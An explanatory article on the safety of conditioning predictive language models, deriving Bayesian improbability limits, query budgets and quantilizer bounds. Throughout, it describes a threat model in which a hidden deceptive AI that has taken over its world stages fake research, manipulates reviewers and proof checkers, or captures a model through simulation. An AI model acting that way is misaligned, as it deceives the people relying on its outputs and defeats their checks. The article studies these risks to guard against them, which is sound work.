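# Keeping conditions plausible when conditioning a predictive model: improbability limits, believable wording, small steps and independent checks

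## What conditioning is and how an improbable condition misleads the model

A predictive model is a machine-learning system that predicts observations from those it already has. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin as predictive models of text. Developers train them on an enormous collection of documents to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Conditioning a predictive model means giving it observations that it must treat as having occurred, called the condition, and then reading its predictions of what will accompany them. The condition is usually typed in as a prompt.

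In 2022, several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, proposed conditioning as a way to get excellent work from a powerful predictive model. The user describes a situation in which the work exists, and the model predicts what the work contains. But the user chooses only the situation, and the model infers how the work came to exist. If competent people would hardly ever have produced such a work, a hoaxer or a hostile AI may be its more likely author, and the model will then predict what that author would have written.

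### How a prompt acts as a condition

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare training a language model to the task of predicting what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text: someone writes something, it ends up on the internet, and a developer's software scrapes it, filters it and splits it into tokens. To predict that text well, a model needs some representation of the hidden states of the world, which the text reflects but does not spell out, such as who is writing, what they know and what is happening around them. Hubinger and colleagues guess that models represent the author's immediate surroundings in the most detail and distant events in the least.

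A prompt then works as evidence about hidden states. Entering a text amounts to stipulating that it appeared in the data, and the continuation comes from the possible worlds that would most probably have produced it. Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike. A strong enough model would have to account for how society had changed by then and how long before the impact the broadcast could still go out, though the prompt mentions neither. Jose also stresses that a condition sorts outcomes by how likely they are, not how good they are, so a prompt asking for a lot of paperclips would probably be continued with someone buying them in a shop.

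The model also infers things about the past from a condition. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. These inferences depend on what the model has already learned. Given the observation that Evan Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a poorly informed model might infer that he wanted to go home to family, while a model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Once the ordinary explanations are ruled out, an exotic one can become the most likely even if it is improbable in itself.

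There is some evidence that real networks do this kind of inference, at least on toy problems. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on strings of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. They could read a running probability distribution over the unseen states from the networks' internal activity. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same in six open-source language models prompted with data from 40 such processes. Their best linear readouts reached R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Symbol strings are very different from research papers, though, and *Planting a Latent Variable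 in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes the fair objection that a network may track hidden states in a toy language but not in a natural one. None of these experiments tests whether a model weighs human researchers against a hidden AI as the source of a document.

### Observations, never facts

The user can only give the model observations, whatever the model can infer from them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a diamond in a vault, an example from earlier work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world instead of what a sensor would show. The user can condition on the camera showing the diamond in its place, but a thief who takes the diamond and sets up a screen in front of the camera produces the same footage, so the condition cannot distinguish the two cases. They call this kind of condition an observation conditional.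 Similarly, with text, a user can supply a news report that every laboratory has stopped building advanced AI, but cannot supply the fact that they have stopped.

Dates and web addresses help somewhat if the training data included them as labels, but a label is just another observation that somebody could have faked or got wrong. A date inside the prompt helps even less because, as Treutlein noted in *Training goals for large language models* (2022), a text from 2030 may look exactly like one written today by someone pretending to write in 2030.

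Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to address this gap in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose rewriting most training sources as "someone claimed X" and keeping a separate form for "X is true", so that a user could ask directly whether X is true. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they describe the latent-knowledge problem as only partially mitigated. The restriction to observations still applies to models trained on ordinary text.

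### One request and its rival explanations

Suppose a research group wants to solve a hard open problem in alignment. It gives a predictive model the opening of a paper that appears to solve the problem and is dated within the next twelve months, then has the model write the rest. The text the model produces depends on where papers with such openings come from.

Hubinger and colleagues tried a crude version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is a sensible prediction of what a page with that heading would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. On the predictive reading, the added words contributed no alignment research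 but changed who the author probably was. Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt at a solution or just its prediction of how a document claiming one would sound. The result is even harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained this model beyond pure prediction.

For the research group's paper, at least five explanations compete.

- The work is real. Human researchers solved the problem within the year and wrote up the result. This is the natural explanation, the one in which the condition came about as the user intends.
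- It is fiction or parody. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would, Hubinger and colleagues remark, make a great April Fools' post on the forum LessWrong. Training data already contains such things: a commenter on Treutlein's post searched the same forum for writing "from the future" and the first link was a game of inventing encyclopedia articles from it.
- The author is mistaken. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, imagines a prompt in which "Alice" introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher. One person who fits the prompt is Confused Alice, who sincerely believes this, happens to do well on the user's test questions and is simply overconfident.
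- The text is a prompt. People publish prompts, so prompts end up in training data. An opening too remarkable to have appeared in any journal may be most probable as something a person typed into a language model, and then the natural continuation is more of the prompt.
- A deceptive AI arranged it. In the world the model is predicting, such an AI wrote the paper or steered the people who did. This is the manipulated explanation.

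Fiction, error and prompts mostly waste the user's time. Hubinger and colleagues class fiction and prompts as minor challenges, partly because anyone selling language models has to deal with the prompt problem anyway. They address fiction by also conditioning on the paper staying online for several days, none of them April 1st, and on other experts publishing detailed analyses of it. Jermyn treats Confused Alice the same way. The user can write in the prompt that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed every solution.

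That remedy does much less against a deceptive AI. Jermyn points out that an Alice who had taken over the world could also have manipulated the researchers and the proof checkers, so the user should ask for some of the proofs and check them personally. Each added confirmation also makes the condition harder for honest researchers to meet, while an AI that controls the evidence can stage seven endorsements about as easily as one. Observations that rule out a joke or a blunder can therefore make manipulation a more likely explanation than it was before.

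### Why a deceptive AI is a candidate at all

As AI systems improve, impressive work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author, whether or not any AI is deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a program. Some of the possible AI authors would be harmless, but the user has no direct way to select them.

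In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) offer a motive for the deceptive author. In their scenario, an AI has secretly taken over its world. It expects that people in other possible worlds, where it does not exist, will run predictions of worlds like its own and copy any alignment research they find there. Staging fake research takes it little effort, and if those people build what the research describes, the AI gains influence in a world it could not otherwise reach. It might act this way because it suspects it is inside a simulation, or because it follows a decision theory on which acting for the sake of merely possible worlds makes sense.

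Hubinger and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but they reply that a full solution to alignment within a year, by the ordinary route, is also very improbable. If the condition is demanding enough, the stranger of these two explanations can be the more likely one. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples of hostile superintelligence, as long as the model assigns some probability above zero to one existing. The output can also be untrustworthy even if the model is not superintelligent itself. A human researcher doing their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write is not a trustworthy source of advice, and a model of roughly human ability in the same role deserves no more trust.

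### Where the problem came from, and what it assumes

Jermyn's post responded to a suggestion by Hubinger and was hopeful on the whole. It assumed that the model stays accurate whatever it is conditioned on. Its most ambitious prompt describes a humanity that bans research into machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, spends 2% of its economic output on alignment for two thousand years and finally publishes a textbook. A reader objected in the comments that if a future is very unlikely to follow from today's world, more of its probability will tend to come from other pasts, including one where a deceptive AI took over a few years ago. Jermyn asked why that should be more likely than humans having done something odd. By September 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger had called this worry the "central puzzle" of the approach and had written down the assumptions behind it, which the 2023 paper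 largely shares.

In this picture, the predictor is highly accurate and generalises well to unfamiliar conditions. It has no aims beyond predicting the text in front of it, and it does not choose its predictions for their effects on the world. It is uncertain whether this describes assistants that companies have trained further on human ratings. Lucassen and Hubinger also stipulate that the predictor gives no weight to the possibility that outsiders are simulating its whole world, and that it predicts as if nobody in the predicted world reads its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues drop those two stipulations and treat the resulting problems separately.

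The assumptions about the deceptive AI are deliberately pessimistic. The AI may exist in the predicted world even if it doesn't exist in the user's. It knows that people run such queries, can predict which condition they will use, and can make its world satisfy that condition with probability close to 1. It can also write an output so manipulative that reading it once is enough for the user to lose.

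Jermyn, commenting on the September post, noted how heavily the argument depends on the AI anticipating the condition perfectly. An AI that had to guess the condition would often be wrong, and a user could make guessing harder by choosing at random from ten equally useful conditions. Lucassen doubted that randomising would help, because a user content with any of the ten could condition on "one of these ten happens", which is more probable and so carries less risk for the same benefit. Jermyn accepted the point, although Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomising. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a weaker AI that would meet the condition only some of the time. Users could then safely use less probable conditions, but there would still be a limit to how improbable those conditions could be. The assumption of a fatal output seems more open to challenge, since it leaves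 almost no role for checking a paper after the model has written it.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is safe only when hostile AIs are unlikely to arise, so naive conditioning works only where things were going to turn out well anyway. For the method to reduce any risk, the user has to choose conditions carefully to keep the predicted author human.

### Four safeguards and an invented example

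Four precautions follow from the argument, and each appears in the 2023 paper, at least in an early form. An improbability limit caps how unlikely a query, or a whole series of queries, may be, so that the natural explanation stays more likely than the manipulated one. Believable wording gives the condition the form of a genuine observation, so the model assigns less probability to its being fiction or a prompt. Splitting replaces one large request with several modest ones, each of which human researchers could plausibly have fulfilled. Independent checks test the finished output in a way that doesn't depend on trusting its source.

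An example shows the sizes involved; all of its numbers are invented. The research group from before wants its paper within a year, and the paper depends on ten steps. In the model's estimate, human researchers would manage each step with probability 1 in 4, given that they had managed the earlier ones. The natural probability of the whole result is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

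Such numbers are easier to handle as bits of improbability. An event of probability $p$ has $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a 1-in-1,000 event has about 10. Each of the group's steps has 2 bits, and the full paper has 20.

Before anyone applies a condition, the model also assigns a probability of 1 in a million to a manipulated world, where a deceptive AI is already in control and would be certain to make the paper appear. The probability that researchers honestly produce the paper is about the same. Setting aside fiction, error and prompts, the text the group reads would therefore be roughly as likely to come from the AI as from the researchers.

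## Setting a limit on how improbable a condition may be

If the research group asked for less than the full paper, the honest explanation would be much more probable than the manipulated one. The group can work out how much less to ask for with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. To do so, it needs to estimate the risk before any conditioning and decide how much risk to accept afterwards.

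### From Bayes' rule to a number of bits

Let $M$ be the event that the output comes from a bad source, and $C$ the condition. Then

$$P(M\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(C)}\;\le\;\frac{P(M)}{P(C)},$$

because $P(C\mid M)$ cannot exceed 1. So conditioning on something with probability 1 in 100 makes a bad source at most 100 times as likely as it was before. The inequality needs no theory of what a deceptive AI wants or how clever it is, and it holds equally well if $M$ stands for parody or an honest mistake.

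One awkward feature is that $P(C)$ counts every way the condition could come about, including manipulation. Users are more likely to have a view on the natural probability $x = P(C\mid \text{not } M)$, and the odds form of Bayes' rule works with $x$ directly:

$$\frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(\text{not }M\mid C)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(C\mid M)}{x}.$$

If an AI can arrange any condition it likes, then $P(C\mid M)=1$, and conditioning on $C$ multiplies the odds of manipulation by $1/x$. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* treats this increase as the basic risk of making a query. Each additional bit of improbability doubles the odds.

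The group starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000,000 that the paper comes from a manipulated world, and asks for something with $x = 1/1{,}048{,}576$. This raises the odds to about 1.05 to 1, a 51% chance. If the group will accept only a 1% chance, the odds can be at most 1 to 99, so $x$ must be at least 99 in a million, or roughly 1 in 10,100. That is an improbability limit of 13.3 bits.

| Bits of improbability | Natural probability | Chance of a manipulated source |
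| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 13.3 | 1 in 10,100 | 1% |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 6% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 94% |

A single query could cover six of the paper's ten steps, at 12 bits and a risk of about 0.4%, but a seventh would raise these to 14 bits and 1.6%. The risk rises quickly past the limit, so errors in $x$ matter a lot, and $x$ is hard to measure. If the group trusts its estimate only to within 3 bits, it should plan for odds eight times worse than calculated and stop at about 10 bits.

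### Two floors that the user does not choose

Hubinger and colleagues describe the limit as a minimum probability for a safe condition. The model assigns some baseline probability to a malign superintelligence already existing, and if a user conditions on anything less probable than that, the output should in expectation come from the superintelligence. In the example, the minimum is 1 in a million, and the 1% tolerance keeps the group about a hundred times above it.

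The model's credence matters here, regardless of what the user believes. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the baseline could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a powerful predictor, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing. The model may also assign the condition a different probability than the user does. A user might regard a major nuclear war as a fairly modest assumption, while the model, with its advanced picture of international politics, gives it an extremely low probability. The query would then be much more dangerous than the user supposes.

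Nuclear war, the destruction of chip factories or a long slump in the field would slow AI development, so conditioning on one of them lowers the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI during the predicted period. That chance is a separate risk, which grows with the length of the period. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that predicting ten years ahead might be fine but predicting a thousand probably would not be. Such conditions don't protect against a dangerous AI that already exists at the start, since it could fake the reports of a war. If the model gives a nuclear war a probability of 1 in 100, conditioning on it also uses 6.6 bits, which is half the group's allowance.

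If the AI were weaker and could meet the group's condition only one time in eight, the limit would rise by 3 bits at the same risk. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest lowering $P(M)$, the probability of a hidden superintelligence, by predicting the past. A developer would train the model only on data from before some date and ask for predictions no later than the present, so $P(M)$ would be the probability as of that earlier date. If this made $P(M)$ a thousand times smaller, the limit would rise by 10 bits to about 23, and the 20-bit paper would fall within it, with a risk of 0.1%. This estimate is probably too generous, because researchers working from the earlier date would presumably have been less likely to write the paper.

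Training only on old data also wastes everything written since. The alternative is to train on all the data and then condition on a past that went differently, but the training data includes what really happened. Given a nuclear war in 2020, the model might infer that the account is fiction or that deceptive AIs manipulated the past. Lucassen and Hubinger mention that removing the training data that makes a manipulative AI seem likely would also lower the baseline, but would make the model somewhat less capable.

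The other floor is the probability the model assigns to being in a simulation whose operator produced its training data. A future malign AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its predictions, and could get the model to predict almost anything by changing the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. No condition rules it out, not even one about the past, because anything the user describes could also happen inside the simulation.

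The limit depends on the sum of the two credences. Suppose the model in the example also gives probability 1 in 10,000 to a simulation whose operators would meet any condition. The 1% tolerance then allows 6.6 bits of improbability instead of 13.3. If that credence is 1 in 100, the tolerance allows none. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that models its "camera" as one specific physical process and so excludes simulated data, but they expect confirming this would require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

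### Conditions that are never worth using

The 1% tolerance was the group's own choice. Lucassen and Hubinger's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a rule for when a query cannot make sense, however much risk the user will accept. Under this rule, a user should never condition on an event whose natural probability is below the prior odds of manipulation multiplied by the odds of succeeding in some other way.

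To see where this comes from, write $O(M)$ for the prior odds of manipulation and $O(S)$ for the odds of success by the other route. After conditioning, the odds that the output is honest are $x/O(M)$. Even if an honest output guarantees success, the query beats the alternative only when

$$\frac{x}{O(M)} > O(S), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > O(M)\times O(S).$$

If the group has an even chance of succeeding some other way, then $O(S)=1$ and the cut-off is 1 in a million, or 19.9 bits. The 20-bit request is slightly over this limit, since it gives a 49% chance of an honest paper and the alternative has a 50% chance of success. If the alternative has a 90% chance, the cut-off is 16.8 bits. At 99% it is 13.3 bits, the same limit that the group reached by choosing a 1% tolerance.

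The alternative can be to stop and let events take their course. As good results accumulate, stopping becomes a better option, and the cut-off tightens until no further query is worthwhile. Lucassen and Hubinger don't recommend going near the cut-off. A plan that close would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts and would sacrifice a large share of possible futures to improve the rest.

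The rule is much too permissive for a user with poor alternatives. Suppose the group's only other option is to solve the problem itself, with the same 1-in-a-million chance. The rule then allows conditions of up to about 40 bits, where the output would almost certainly come from the manipulator. The limit is this high because the rule treats an ordinary failure as equally bad as a manipulated success. That fits the setting Lucassen and Hubinger have in mind, in which failing to solve alignment in time is a catastrophe. A group that would merely go without a paper should set a much lower limit.

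The same assumption lies behind their comparison between predicting the results of a plan and carrying it out. Let $n$ be the model's prior probability that the predicted world is free of manipulation, and $c$ the chance that the plan works naturally. Carrying it out succeeds with probability $c$. Conditioning on its success gives an honest result with probability

$$\frac{nc}{nc+1-n},$$

which is larger than $c$ whenever $n > 1/(2-c)$. For a long shot, $c$ is close to zero and the threshold is barely above one half. Lucassen and Hubinger conclude that people should probably be predicting such plans rather than executing them, at least for now. The calculation takes for granted that the user's own world contains no manipulator.

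### A limit for a whole series of queries

A research programme would send the model many queries, and under the pessimistic assumptions a single manipulated output is enough to lose. The chance that at least one of $N$ outputs comes from a bad source is at most the sum of the individual chances. When these are small and every query has natural probability $x$,

$$\text{total risk}\;\lesssim\;\frac{N\,P(M)}{x}.$$

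Suppose the group wants to send 1,000 queries and still accepts only a 1% chance that any of them goes wrong. Each query may then carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, so $x$ must be at least 1 in 10, and the limit per query drops from 13.3 bits to 3.3 bits. That allows one of the paper's 2-bit steps per query, but not two. Each doubling of the number of queries lowers the limit by 1 bit. At 10,000 queries the limit is 0 bits, because the risks would add up to 1% even if every condition were certain to hold.

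The queries don't have to be equally improbable, but the group has to keep the sum of $1/x$ over all its queries below 10,000. One query at 12 bits uses 4,096 of that and leaves room for about 1,470 queries at 2 bits. Because one improbable query can use so much of the limit, a series needs a running total as well as a cap on each query. The sum applies to queries that the group runs separately. If the group feeds one output into the next condition, the improbabilities compound.

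Hubinger and colleagues note that if each query has an independent probability $p$ of sampling a deceptive AI, a user can run roughly $1/p$ queries before expecting to sample one. At the single-query limit of 13.3 bits, that is about 100 queries.

The total risk is lower if the risks of separate queries are correlated. The model's predictions may already settle whether deceptive AIs are behind this kind of condition, leaving only the user in doubt. Then either all the outputs are bad or none are, and the thousandth query adds no risk to the first. But the 1-in-a-million figure in the example is the model's own uncertainty, so every new sample carries that risk again. Lucassen and Hubinger add that a manipulative AI could exploit this distinction by hiding its traces from the internet. This could keep the model uncertain about the AI's existence, which would make the outcomes of separate queries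 less correlated and a long series more dangerous. It seems safest to budget for the sum of the risks of all the queries, since the total risk can't exceed that sum, whatever the correlation.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider running similar queries together and taking a majority vote, so that an occasional bad sample is outvoted. This works only if producing a bad sample is harmless in itself. It would fail, for instance, if the model predicted an AI that tries to hack the computer it is running on.

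### The same guarantee in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked out the same trade-off in 2015 while looking for an alternative to systems that always choose the action with the highest score. In such systems, the top score may belong to an unusual action that exploits a gap in the scoring. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from using the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. Among strategies that meet the same limit on expected harm, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

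The proof is short. Picking from the best fraction $q$ makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution $\gamma$. For any cost $c(a)\ge 0$, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Conditioning satisfies the same inequality with $q=P(C)$, because $P(a\mid C)\le P(a)/P(C)$ for every output $a$ and its source. Let the cost be 1 if the output comes from a bad source and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a bad source, and the inequality becomes the bound $P(M\mid C)\le P(M)/P(C)$. The improbability limit is thus a quantilizer guarantee whose base distribution is the predictive model's unconditioned output.

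Jermyn explored this link in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) and was unimpressed. Drawing $1/q$ samples from a generative model and keeping the best gives a quantilizer, but a 20-bit selection takes about a million samples. The method also needs a base distribution that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output. Nobody knows how to specify one, and a prompt for "a good person" may return somebody who only thinks they are good. As $q$ shrinks, the samples come from increasingly unusual authors, perhaps eventually from a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to exactly the extent that it is more powerful.

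A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems that are not generative models, and that the bigger worry is a training distribution that was already unsafe. The arithmetic supports the second point. If $P(M)$ is 1 in a million, the group can use a condition with up to 13 bits of improbability, or about 1 in 8,000. If $P(M)$ is above 1%, careful conditioning cannot bring the risk within the group's tolerance unless the condition itself is evidence against manipulation, which the assumption of a fully capable manipulator rules out.

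The guarantee also depends on how costs behave. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the score the system can see and a hidden part that the designer left out. A quantilizer has a useful guarantee if the average hidden loss in the base distribution is at most some small $k$ and no action has a hidden benefit above a fixed ceiling. When the ceiling is zero, the hidden loss is at most $k/q$ on average. Single actions may be extremely costly, provided they are rare enough in the base distribution to keep the average small. (Another commenter on Jermyn's post said that the hidden cost of every action has to be bounded above, which is stricter than Carey's theorem requires.)

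Without the ceiling, large hidden benefits can cancel out large hidden harms in the average. Suppose 1% of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful 1%. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution keeps any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

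The group's limit meets these requirements because its cost is never negative and averages $P(M)$. But the limit covers only the probability of a bad source. If one manipulated paper would do damage $L$, the expected damage is up to $P(M)L/P(C)$, so a 1% tolerance may be far too high when $L$ is the damage from a global catastrophe.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the visible score differed from the intended one. The quantilizers beat reward maximisers on all three. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation of human demonstrations at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained systems had seen only a finite sample of demonstrations and only approximated an ideal quantilizer,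 so they could fall short of the guarantee. A real predictive model likewise only approximates ideal conditioning, so its actual risk could exceed the calculated risk.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also work poorly in repeated games. When two separate choices each use $q=1/8$, some pairs of actions can become 64 times as likely as in the base distribution, and so can any harm that only those pairs cause. The group's total for a series avoids this because it counts each manipulated output as a separate loss, but it doesn't protect against outputs that are harmless individually but harmful together.

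### Ordinary prompts and randomly chosen conditions

Carey later objected in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that GPT-3 and similar systems can be modeled as quantilizers, but their $q$, the likelihood that a human would write the given prompt, is tiny. If the objection held in full, it would make the limit useless. Suppose the opening of the group's paper is 150 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 8 on average. The exact text then has 450 bits of improbability, and a bound of $2^{450}$ times the original risk is too large to guarantee anything.

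The objection is right about the simple bound, which assumes that a bad source would produce the exact text with certainty. The odds form depends instead on how much more likely the manipulator is to produce that text than honest researchers are. Most of the 450 bits reflect arbitrary choices of wording, and an AI that cannot foresee those choices is no more likely to make them than anyone else, so those bits cancel out of the comparison. If the AI can foresee the user's prompt word for word, as the most pessimistic assumptions allow, nothing cancels and practically every prompt is over the limit.

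In the comments on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests choosing the condition at random. For example, any of 1,000 different weather patterns might push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction. If the AI guesses the chosen pattern with probability $p$, the odds of manipulation change by a factor of $p/x$ instead of $1/x$, and $p/x$ could even be less than 1.

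Lucassen answered with some small examples. In one, the user conditions on an event picked at random from four mutually exclusive events, each useful and each with natural probability 1/4. The AI guesses the event correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds of manipulation don't change. But the four events cover every possibility, so the user would have got one of them without conditioning. In another example, each event has natural probability 1/8. The AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds of manipulation double. Conditioning on "one of these four happens", which has probability 1/2, also doubles the odds and is just as useful.

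The pattern holds for any $K$ mutually exclusive and equally useful conditions of probability $x$. Choosing at random changes the odds by $(1/K)/x$. The broader condition has probability $Kx$, so it changes them by the same amount, $1/(Kx)$. If the conditions are compatible, a capable manipulator can arrange all of them at once, so choosing at random gains nothing. The broader condition is still at least as probable as any single one. As Jermyn put it, the advice is to use the least specific condition that works, though Lucassen thought randomising might still provide some benefit with no downside in more complicated situations.

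Random choice may still have a practical use, because a user has to give a language model some particular wording, even though a formula can refer to "one of these texts". If the group draws its wording at random from a large set of equally natural ones, only the improbability of the request's content counts, as it would under the broader condition. For the paper, that is 20 bits rather than 450, provided the AI cannot predict the draw.

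The content can be too specific as well. Lucassen and Hubinger advise thinking through a detailed scenario to estimate how likely a plan is to work, and then conditioning on the broadest statement that would suffice. Suppose the group's prompt also names the laboratory that solves the problem, a 1-in-8 guess, and the month of publication, a 1-in-12 guess. Those details use up 3 and 3.6 bits, together about half of the 13.3-bit allowance, without improving the research.

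## Estimating how improbable a condition is to the model

The 13.3-bit limit depends on the natural probability of the condition and the prior probability of a manipulated source, both of which the example supplied. A real user would have to estimate the values the model itself uses for both. A language model directly provides only the probability of a string of tokens, which is a different quantity.

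### The probability of a text and the probability of an event

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. If a text $t$ reports an event $E$, then

$$P(t)=P(E)\,P(t\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(t\mid\text{not }E).$$

The factor $P(t\mid E)$ is tiny for anything longer than a few words, because people could report the same event in many ways. That is why only 20 of the 450 bits in the opening of the group's paper come from its content. A longer opening about the same result would add many more bits without making the result less likely. An extra detail, such as the month of publication, makes the described event less likely, but we can't tell from the token total which bits come from details and which from phrasing.

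Adding up the probabilities of all possible wordings of a condition would give its total probability, but nobody can list them all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how likely a model was to give dangerous instructions. Computing the probability of one fixed sentence takes a single pass through the network, but that probability excludes the same instructions with the words in another order.

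The second term of the formula causes an error in the other direction. Novels, hoaxes and military exercises describe nuclear wars that never happened, so texts reporting a nuclear war may be much more probable than an actual one.

Comparing matched texts removes some of the wording problem. The user writes two texts of the same length and style, one reporting $E$ and the other reporting an event $F$ whose probability is roughly known. Leaving false reports aside,

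$$\frac{P(t_E)}{P(t_F)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(t_E\mid E)}{P(t_F\mid F)},$$

and if the match is good the last factor is close to 1. It has to be very good, though. Between two 450-bit texts, a 3% difference in how predictable the wording is comes to 13.5 bits, which is more than the group's whole limit. Averaging over many pairs reduces accidental differences, but it can't correct for the fact that a war gets far more coverage than its absence. The comparison seems most useful for two versions of one prompt that differ in a single detail. If the only change is the name of the laboratory, the tokens of that name show roughly how many bits it costs.

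### Asking for a forecast

The user can also ask the model how likely the event is. AI systems have become very good at such questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024. But in a more recent comparison, reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

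These contests mostly measure accuracy, but the limit requires calibration, which means that events given a probability of 1 in 100 should happen about once in 100 cases. An overconfident forecaster can still get a good Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports calibration separately. Calibration appears decent at ordinary probabilities. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI systems would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and their calibration errors on the largest benchmark were between 2.1 and 4.5 percentage points. Training can also improve calibration. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained on the outcomes of real events was better calibrated than a much larger model without that training.

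These measures are almost useless for events as rare as 1 in 10,000. Both the forecasting benchmark and *Scalable Delphi* sort forecasts into ten equal bins, so 1 in 100 and 1 in a million fall in the same bin. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors at this scale. If the true probability is 1 in a million and the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the expected score worsens by only about a millionth, although the forecast is off by 10 bits. Checking calibration directly at the group's limit would take tens of thousands of resolved questions.

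The group could instead ask the model about each step of its paper separately. A probability of 1 in 4 is in the range where forecasts can be checked, and multiplying the answers gives the probability of the whole, but it also multiplies the errors. Suppose the model gives 25% for every step when the correct figure is 20%, an error close to those in *Scalable Delphi*. The six-step query then has 13.9 bits of improbability instead of 12, and its risk is 1.5% instead of 0.4%, which exceeds the group's 1% tolerance. Over all ten steps, the estimated probability would be about nine times too high. Each question after the first is also conditional ("if the first three steps succeed, how likely is the fourth?"), and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

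### Whose probability counts

The limit depends on the model's own probability for the condition, so it would be a mistake for the group to use an external forecast instead, even if it is more accurate, as it was on the 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026). There, a calibrated external forecast had a Brier score of 0.076, against 0.095 for the best language model on its own (lower is better).

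In Hubinger and colleagues' nuclear war example, suppose the user estimates the chance of a war at 1 in 100, but the model's probability is 1 in 100,000. The user thinks the condition has an improbability of 6.6 bits and a 0.01% risk of a manipulated source, when the actual figures are 16.6 bits and 9%.

Hubinger and colleagues think users can avoid this mistake when predicting the future by eliciting the model's probabilities before conditioning on anything. They expect this to be much harder for a counterfactual present. A model trained on later data gives a probability near zero when asked directly whether there was a nuclear war in 2020. The user would need to know what probabilities the model assigns to the competing explanations for a report of such a war. This isn't a normal forecasting question, and no outcome will ever show whether those probabilities were right.

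A model's stated forecast may also differ from the probability it uses when predicting text. If the system is purely predictive, its answer to "how likely is this?" is a prediction of what some author would write in reply, and a cautious author might say 1% about almost anything. Alexander notes that the most accurate AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built around a model. Their forecasts are even further from the probabilities the bare model would use to continue a prompt.

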